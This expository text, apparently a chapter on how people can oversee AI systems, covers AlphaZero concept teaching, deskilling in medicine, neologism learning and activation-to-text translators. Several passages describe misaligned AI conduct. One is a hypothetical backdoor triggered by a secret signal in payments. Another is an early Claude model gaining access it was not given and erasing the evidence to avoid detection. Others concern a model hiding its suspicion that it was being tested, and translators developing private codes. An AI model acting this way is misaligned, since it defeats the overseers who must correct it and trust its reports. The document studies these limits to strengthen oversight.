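The sample bound assumes that the learner can find a rule that fits the examples. This may be impossible in practice, even when a short rule exists. Kearns and Valiant showed this using public-key cryptography. Alice publishes a procedure that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, and keeps the decryption key secret. Eve, an eavesdropper, can make as many examples as she likes by encrypting her own messages. If she could learn from these examples how to decrypt messages, she could read those sent to Alice. So if the encryption is secure, no efficient learner can work out how to decrypt from examples, even though decryption is easy for anyone with the key.

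RSA, a widely used encryption system, can be shown with small numbers. Alice multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send her the number 4, Bob computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Because Alice knows the primes, she can compute (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and find her secret exponent, 7, for which 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. She then computes 31⁷ and divides by 33, and the remainder is Bob's number, 4.

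Anyone can factor 33, but real keys often use products 2,048 bits long. The secret exponent needed to decide whether "the original number was odd" fits into 2,048 bits, so by the sample bound about 28,500 examples are enough to identify a good rule. Eve's computer could produce them quickly, but finding any rule even slightly better than guessing is as hard as breaking RSA.

Kearns and Valiant used such functions to prove that, unless RSA and related encryption systems are insecure, no efficient algorithm can learn every Boolean formula of moderate size, or every small circuit of a type that resembles a simplified neural network. Angluin's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* showed under similar assumptions that letting learners choose their own questions doesn't solve the problem.

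Some learning problems are hard only because the learner has to write the answer in a particular form. For example, finding a rule in the form of two checklists joined by "or" is NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient method exists. But an efficient algorithm can learn the same concept if it can write the answer in a more general form. The cryptographic results apply whatever form the learner uses, so a more general form would not help with those problems.

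These results depend on unproven assumptions that have held up so far. In November 2026, AI agents from Google DeepMind made older 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper to attack, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Rumours later that month that an AI model had broken RSA altogether were false (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). A large enough quantum computer would break RSA, but none exists yet.

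### Does the worst case apply to real models?

Kearns and Valiant's theorem is about the worst case, in which the learner has to succeed on every concept in the class and with every source of examples, so a few contrived concepts are enough to make it fail. When a model picks up a concept in ordinary training, as the program AlphaZero did with the chess concepts that grandmasters have since studied, the training shows that an algorithm can learn that concept from data. But a concept that took a model millions of examples to learn could still be out of the reviewer's reach, even with no cryptography involved, unless a teacher or some prior knowledge greatly reduced the number needed.

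Overseers who have the model's weights also have an advantage over Eve, who sees only examples. The weights contain whatever the model uses to compute the concept, including any secret key. Overseers would still have to find it among billions of numbers, which may itself be hard.

The worst case matters more if someone creates it on purpose. A capable system, or a person who tampered with it, could make the agents misbehave only when a payment carried a secret cryptographic signal. The reviewer could study millions of payments without learning to recognise the signal. She would do better to restrict what the agents can do with any payment, so that the signal cannot trigger anything harmful.

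## Training experts on what machines know

Most machine concepts are not hidden on purpose, and a few chess grandmasters seem to have learned some. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that human players lacked, then tried to teach these concepts to four of the world's best players.

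They write H for what humans know and M for what the machine knows. The overlap, M ∩ H, includes the idea that a queen is worth more than a knight. H − M, which only humans know, might include how to exploit a tired opponent, since AlphaZero learned to play the best move against anyone. Their example of M − H, which only the machine knows, is move 37, played by AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

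Most research on interpreting AI systems looks for familiar concepts and so stays within M ∩ H. Such research helps the bank's reviewer find faults she already understands. To follow decisions that depend on an unfamiliar property of payments, she would have to learn something from M − H.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero chooses a move in two stages. Its neural network looks at the position, suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then plays out possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with others that it had rejected. At each step *t*, the network's activations form a vector, z⁺ for the preferred continuation and z⁻ for a rejected one. The researchers looked for a concept vector v that solves

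minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

The product v·z multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results, which gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The term ‖v‖₁ adds up the sizes of the numbers in v. Keeping it small makes most of them zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the network's activations. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the inequality, so in practice the preferred continuation has to score higher by some margin. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only better than nearby ones.

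Suppose the activations at each step were just three numbers, with (2, 5, 1) then (3, 4, 1) in the preferred continuation and (1, 5, 2) then (1, 6, 1) in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) works because the preferred continuation scores 2 and then 3, while the rejected one scores 1 both times. The vector (0, 1, 0) fails at the second step, where the preferred continuation scores 4 and the rejected one scores 6. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

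This method finds new ideas, but also familiar ones and quirks that apply to only one position. To make new ideas more likely, the researchers chose positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. One version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, the rating system for chess players, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the other.

They then tested whether another AI could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. Students improved much more when trained on these positions than on random ones from AlphaZero's games. Brief training on a small set of examples brought them to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of self-play training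 to reach.

The last filter was for novelty. In one late layer of the network, activations for positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. The researchers kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This test is indirect, because an idea that grandmasters know but rarely play could be counted as new.

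The learning stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the novelty stage removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000. Many of the other 983 were probably ideas that players already had or that applied to only one position, so not all of them were beyond human reach.

### Teaching the grandmasters

The puzzles for each surviving concept were positions in which AlphaZero's preferred continuation satisfied the inequalities for that concept. The four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the first set twice.

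| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the last figure as 44 per cent, which is 7 out of 16.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first made a threat with the bishop, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. The trade worked because the pawn's advance had weakened the opponent's king. Without that advance, AlphaZero's side would have been losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four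 puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

The grandmasters studied thirteen concepts in all, a different set for each player. After the teaching, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues suggest that some puzzles may have been harder than others, some concepts may be harder to teach, and players may have overthought their answers. For example, a player who has just seen a series of strange solutions might reject a natural move that is right.

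Luck also matters, because each round had only about four puzzles per concept. If the teaching had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, eight or more would be improvements about one time in 18. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the likely size of chance variation in that average) of 0.12. But thirteen whole-number changes with this pattern of rises and falls can't have a standard error below about 0.32, so the evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies.

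The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers would be surprising, and looked harder for odd moves the second time. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for hidden ideas. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the AI students. But few players of this strength were available, so they chose to try more concepts instead.

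An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster could have been marked wrong for a different move that was nearly as good, or marked right for a move chosen for the wrong reason. This matters little in chess, because AlphaZero's judgement is far better than any person's and it has no incentive to mislead anyone. The bank's reviewer, however, has to learn from agents whose judgement she is supposed to check, and learning to agree with them would not help her find their mistakes.

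The pupils were also unusually well prepared. The researchers chose champions because they suspected that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could learn these concepts, and four champions spent considerable time learning thirteen of them. The result is good evidence that people can learn some of M − H, but it doesn't show how much they can learn or whether an ordinary engineer could do the same.

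### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers many more players over several years. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on the new methods appeared. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off at about two points above the old level in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

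Access to the program seems to have caused the improvement. Shin and colleagues compared players who could use it with players in the Korean Army who could not. The army players did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Military service may also have left the army players less time to practise, but the comparison is still better evidence than a rise in the average alone.

Players could have improved by copying the program's moves or by understanding them. Many do play more like a machine. Researchers compared the moves in 300 years of human games with those chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor. The moves matched more and more often over time, with a steep rise after 2017. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* hypothesizes that people copy the machine's solutions and pass them on. A player can do this with an opening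 sequence without knowing why it works, but then won't know how to respond if the opponent plays something else.

Some evidence suggests that players learned more than set moves. In 2023, Shin and colleagues found that human players made more new moves after the programs arrived, and that novelty was associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes the same research as showing a remarkable increase in new openings between 2018 and 2021. But a move that is new in human games may be one the player saw on a computer. Performance in positions the player has not studied is a better test of understanding, and the grandmasters' final puzzles were a small test of this kind.

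Even the improved players remain far behind the machines. No human Go player has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the standard Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one in 1,600 games against it. Two years of studying with Go programs made professionals better, but it did not bring them close to being able to check the programs' play unaided.

### Human concepts in the deeper layers

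Training experts would be easier if machines mostly used human concepts and added a few of their own. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations, although AlphaZero was trained without human games.

A later study of a different chess program is less encouraging. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, NeurIPS conference, 2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers trained probes, simple programs that use the network's activations to predict whether a position contains a given concept. The six concepts included control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away. In the early layers,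 the best probes were right up to about 85 per cent of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, where 50 per cent is guessing.

Lomasov and colleagues also tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 positions with the same six concepts. Probes trained on ordinary chess did 1 to 12 percentage points worse on these positions, depending on the concept and the type of probe. The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers become "alien".

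The measurements support a narrower conclusion, because a probe can fail for several reasons. The network may have replaced a human concept with one of its own, or it may have finished using the concept and kept only the information needed to choose a move. The concept may also still be present in a form that these probes can't read. Limited training data may partly explain the failures too, since the most elaborate probe, which read the activations for the whole position, was usually the least accurate.

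Even the narrower conclusion matters for oversight, because the deeper layers are closest to the decision. If human concepts are hardest to find there, a reviewer who knows only human concepts will understand the early stages of a calculation better than the final ones. Schut and colleagues also took their new concepts from AlphaZero's late layers, where its games differed most from human games.

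### When the machine does the practice

Go players used AI to learn, reviewing their games with it and then playing without it. At work, people usually use AI to get the job done, and they may learn little from it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases on paper. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who could not scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

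They may even become worse. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the system's introduction with examinations done without it in the three months after, when the doctors were using it for other patients.

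The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If a loss of skill caused the drop, the doctors were now missing about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found an adenoma. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, according to The Hospitalist.

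A loss of skill may not have caused the drop, because the researchers did not assign patients at random. If doctors tended to use the AI system for patients at higher risk, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could not rule out every other change over the six months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The drop was also larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Perhaps their doctors had more skill to lose, but a centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will often have a lower rate in the next, even if its doctors are just as skilled.

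A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 millimetres across.

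| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the system. Once it was gone, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were not significantly different from those at the start. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. So the system didn't damage the doctors' skills, but it didn't teach them anything that clearly lasted either.

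The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI system is gone. They cite a finding that doctors move their eyes less across the screen when such a system is running, a habit that might carry over to examinations without it. The Norwegian results are also consistent with a modest loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12.

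Another 2026 study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection held steady for three years after a similar system arrived. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Overall, the evidence for lasting deskilling is weak, but the Polish result is a reason for concern about people who use AI every day and occasionally have to work without it.

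The bank's reviewer would be in that position if a second machine flagged suspicious changes for her. She would need her own skill most when the machine missed something, but she would have had little recent practice at finding faults without it. The bank could have her review some changes without the machine's help, including some with planted faults, and track her results. Sánchez likewise proposes regular checks of doctors' unassisted competence, though nobody has yet shown that such checks prevent skills from declining.

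General training about AI does not seem to be enough. In another trial that Sánchez describes, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

### Training against a moving target

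People also have to learn before the system changes. In 2017 a version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's best Go player, 3–0. A few months later, AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. Human professionals took nearly two years to absorb what they could from such programs.

An outdated Go program can still be a good teacher because its moves remain better than a person's. An overseer, however, needs to understand the system that is running now. If the bank replaces its agents with a new version that classifies payments differently, what she learned about the old version may no longer help and could mislead her. Gaube and colleagues list shorter cycles between development and deployment as one reason it is hard to identify which abilities overseers need.

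A simple calculation shows what matters most. Suppose the reviewers master ten of the agents' concepts a month, a new version arrives every three months, and each new version stops using 30 per cent of the concepts they know. If K is the number of current concepts they know just before a release, then in the long run

K = 0.7K + 30

so K is 100. However many years they train, they will never know more than 100 concepts that are still in use. Learning twice as fast would raise the limit to 200. If each release retired only 5 per cent of their concepts, the limit would be 600 without any faster learning.

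These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how many concepts survive from one version of a system to the next. Schut and colleagues studied a very stable subject, a single program in a game whose rules never change. The bank could make what its reviewers have to learn more stable by replacing its agents less often, or by testing before a new version goes live whether the concepts they know still predict its decisions. It could also train reviewers only on concepts that bear on serious harm, which may be a small share of what the agents use. But someone would first have to identify those concepts, including any that no reviewer yet understands.

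## New words and conversation with the model

AlphaZero could show the grandmasters its moves but could not discuss them. The bank's agents run on a language model, so the reviewer can ask them why they hold back a payment and question the answer. This helps only if she and the model use words with the same meanings.

### Why existing words may not fit

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines form different concepts even where they seem to share one. The agents may rate a piece of code as "good", but their notion of good code came from training and may only partly overlap with an engineer's. OpenAI researchers once found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give such a finding a new name,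 because a familiar one encourages people to assume that the machine's concept is the human one.

They also argue that a useful word must be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never come up, while "thing" comes up constantly but conveys little. "Doomscroll" falls in between. They place a complete account of every calculation in a network near the specific extreme, and tests that look only at inputs and outputs near the general one.

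Hewitt and colleagues accept that English may already be able to describe any concept, given enough sentences, but they argue that new words would still be useful. A speaker with no word for "house" would have to repeat the description every time and could never form "houseboat" or "courthouse". A word would also let the reviewer hold the concept as a single chunk in working memory. She would still have to learn the concept, which by Mollica and Piantadosi's estimates takes far more information than learning its name.

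Another objection is that machine concepts will converge on human ones as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between the two may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but should widen once machines can do things that people can't.

### Teaching a model a new word

Their practical proposal is neologism learning, which adds a newly coined word (a neologism) to a language model's vocabulary as a single token. The model represents each token it reads by a vector called an embedding. Researchers train only the new token's embedding and freeze the rest of the model, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

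Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google. Suppose the new word, W, should mean "in one sentence". They took 700 ordinary questions and added "Give me a W answer" to each. They paired each question with one-sentence answers from a stronger model and with Gemma's usual long answers. W's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate", and training then adjusted it to minimise

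L = −log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)) − log σ(βr⁺)

Here r⁺ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the one-sentence answer, and r⁻ is the same for the usual answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed constant. The first term favours a wider gap between r⁺ and r⁻. The second favours making the one-sentence answer more likely, since training could otherwise widen the gap just by making the usual answer less likely.

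The same method can train a word on a machine's preferences. In the earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model score its own answers, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, the model gave answers that scored 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is small, but the answers were informative. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, the model refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. The bank could likewise train a word on the contrast between code changes the agents prefer and those they reject, then ask for a change with more or less of the quality the word stands for.

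A trained word can also convey a property that has no everyday name. One word in the later study stood for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when the prompt contained the word, and 28 per cent when it contained five examples instead.

For familiar concepts, an ordinary instruction may work as well as a trained word. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained a word for short answers by adjusting just 4,096 numbers in another small model, Mistral 7B. The word cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, while a plain request for brevity cut it to 55. For answers suited to children, a plain request worked better than the trained word.

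### Asking for a definition

After training, researchers can ask the model what the new word means, although it has never seen a definition. Hewitt and colleagues check the reply by plug-in evaluation: they put the definition into the prompt in place of the word and see whether the model behaves in the same way. The score is

(result − usual behaviour) ÷ (training examples − usual behaviour)

so 0 per cent means no effect and 100 per cent means an effect as strong as in the training examples. They tested single synonyms and also long descriptions, which Gemini compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word.

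| What the word should produce | Trained word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |

In an earlier informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms for the word that produced one-sentence answers, and its list included "lack". When they then added "Give me a lack answer" to questions, the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to the length of the training examples. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it signals brevity to these models but not to people.

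A person told that W means "lack" would probably expect answers with something missing, and so predict the model's behaviour badly. The definition passed because the test measured its effect on a model. Checking it with a second model didn't reveal the problem either. If the bank used one AI system to check another's definitions, both might therefore accept a word that the reviewer misunderstood.

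The effect may not be specific to "lack". Asking for a "text" answer closed 60 per cent of the gap, so part of the shortening may come from asking for any odd kind of answer. But asking for a "record" answer had no effect, so this can't explain all of it. Some synonyms also seem to reflect the word that training started from. The embeddings for flattery and for wrong answers both started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for them included "unique" and "tiny".

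Long descriptions can mislead too. The word for wrong answers was trained on deliberately incorrect replies, but the model's description of it also called for random characters, misspellings and refusals to engage. Such replies score as wrong, which may be why the description reached 127 per cent without matching the training examples. The model used the new word for frequent use of "like" far better than it could describe it.

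### The model as teacher

With only a definition, the reviewer can't find out what she has misunderstood. Kim and colleagues propose extended conversations with the model, which they call agentic interpretability. The model takes the initiative in explaining and uses what it learns about its users to help them form an accurate picture of how the model works. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and designs puzzles for that player accordingly.

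One proposal is to test the reviewer's understanding by prediction. After the conversation, she would look at new payments, predict which ones the agents will hold back, and compare her predictions with what the agents do. Unlike plug-in evaluation, this tests a person's understanding.

The test should contain equal numbers of held and released payments, so that she can't score well by always predicting the more common outcome. Testing her before the conversation too would show how much she learned from it. If she predicted 90 per cent of each kind correctly after the conversation, each prediction would provide about 0.53 bits of information about the agents' decision, out of a possible 1. She might still be relying on something that usually accompanies the agents' reason, and her predictions would then fail when one occurred without the other.

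Comparing teaching methods is harder, because the user's replies shape the rest of the lesson, so no two people get the same one. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in pupils to make early tests faster and cheaper. The "lack" experiment is a reason for caution, since a lesson that works on another model may not work on a person.

Conversation also gives up completeness in exchange for interaction. The model can adapt to the reviewer and answer her questions, but she learns only about what it raises or what she thinks to ask. She might learn to predict nearly all of the agents' everyday decisions and never hear of a rule that matters once a year. Methods that analyze a model's internals without its cooperation, which Kim and colleagues call inspective interpretability, at least aim to find every mechanism.

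Even an honest model may teach her something false, because models often can't correctly explain why they behave as they do. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers who use grammar correctly but can't state its rules. For a model that may be lying, they suggest questioning it while researchers change its activations, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A lie would then be much harder to maintain, because the model's explanations would have to fit what the researchers see in its activations. The check works only if the researchers can read those activations correctly.

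### Translating activations into sentences

Sparse autoencoders break activations into features that someone still has to interpret. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead produces a written description, using two language models that both start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training adjusts both models to reduce

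‖h − ĥ‖²

The idea is that the reconstructor can recover the vector only if the description contains the vector's information. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average vector and 1 if it recovers every vector exactly. The translators for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the score kept rising. The researchers prevented this by first training the verbalizer on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each vector. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point. The descriptions are therefore fluent partly because of this training, and their fluency is not evidence that they are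 accurate.

Better evidence comes from changing a description and watching what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit" before the model wrote the second line. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. About half the time, the line ended in "mouse" or "house" instead.

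Translations have also led to discoveries that researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

### How a fluent description can be wrong

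These descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But they could establish this only for claims about the text, because there is no similar record against which to check claims about what the model is thinking.

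The reconstruction score does little to expose false details. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from a published translator for the model Qwen-2.5-7B and replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false ones. Only about 2 per cent of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse, a figure Dingeto calls a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. Rewording a description also made little difference, but hiding its content words ruined the score, so the score depends mainly on the gist.

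In toy stories where Dingeto knew every fact, the two halves of the translator also developed private codes: the verbalizer used false words, and the reconstructor learned to rely on them. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored these words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own translators. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the translators' scores only slightly. But a paraphrase of a false statement still makes the same false claim, so a code like the ones Dingeto found could survive that test.

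A description can also identify an activation correctly but be wrong about its role. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls an explanation faithful only if it gives an internal state the role that state plays in producing the output. Suppose a description reads "thinking about the transfer limit, in order to get round it". The reconstructor might recover the vector from the first half alone, so the claim about intent in the second half could be false without affecting the score. To test that claim, researchers would have to change the activation and see what the agent does.

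More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that descriptions became less useful for some purposes, such as revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem, while reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims for a short period at the end of training reduced false ones, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

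Other researchers have also changed the training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) score each description against all the activations it could fit, which curbed the growth of false claims in three families of models. Dingeto trains the model under study to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. In tests on small models, the probe could still pick out lies that an opponent had written to score well on reconstruction. But someone has to choose the facts to keep in advance.

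Another limit may remain even with better training. A translator writes in existing words, so it can only describe an unfamiliar machine concept roughly or at length, as Hewitt and colleagues would expect. The model may be unable to put some information into words at all. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a planted back door may be unable to describe the back door's trigger.

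### What translations are good for

These translators have not yet been shown to improve predictions in every use. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether small edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, gave no better predictions than the transcript alone.

Translations of a model's activations do better at revealing things that the model leaves unsaid. When Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to identify the native language of people who had written English essays, it was more accurate when it read translations of its own activations than when it read the essays. In a safety investigation at Anthropic, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain access it hadn't been given and then removed the evidence. Translations of its activations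 described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

Such investigations cover only selected moments, because translating everything would be impractical. Each token translated produces about 500 tokens of description. Translating the 20,600 tokens behind one of the bank's changes would produce about 7.7 million words, slightly more than all the code and explanations the agents produce in a day. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text reduces the volume. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging helped expose fabrications that ran through a whole passage, but made a secret word harder to find when it showed up mainly at one point. Another AI system could read the translations for the reviewer, but she would then depend on that system's judgement as well.

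Anthropic uses these tools with similar reservations. Lindsey reports that turning activations into text is proving feasible and that monitors based on it already run in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough as a primary defence. A suspicious translation can give the reviewer a reason to investigate a change, but she learns much less from an innocent one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 16 sets of tests for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In ten of them, the translations showed such suspicion in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in writing. But in a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, it wrote down its suspicion more often than the translations revealed it. Even translations of the activations for tokens right beside the written suspicion showed no sign of it.

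## Displays, other senses and brain interfaces

The reviewer would have to read any translation of the agents' activations at ordinary reading speed. Engineers have built other ways to send people information, from vibrating sleeves to electrodes in the brain, and some people hope these will let overseers take in more. But a channel's capacity is a poor guide to its value, because a person may be able to tell apart only some of the signals it carries and use only some of those in a decision. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) similarly distinguishes the capacity of a brain implant's interface from the brain states a computer can decode and from the information a person can use, confirm and express.

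### Seeing by ear

The vOICe, a program for blind people, turns pictures into sound. It scans each picture from left to right, giving higher points a higher pitch and brighter points more volume. Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi (2012), in *'Visual' Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*, tested nine blind adults, eight of them blind from birth, after an average of 73 hours of lessons. Each person listened to a picture of a letter E converted into sound and had to say which of four directions its arms pointed.

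The pictures had 25,344 pixels, and the median participant could make out about as much detail as 4,500 pixels would show. But a choice among four directions settles at most 2 bits, and it took 9.16 seconds on average:

2 bits ÷ 9.16 s ≈ 0.2 bits/s

Participants had to get more than 60 per cent of the directions right to pass at a given letter size. At 60 per cent, an answer carries only about 0.4 bits. The test may understate their abilities, because nobody told them to hurry and a picture contains much more information than the direction of one letter. During training they could copy the posture of someone standing a few metres away and walk down crowded corridors without bumping into things.

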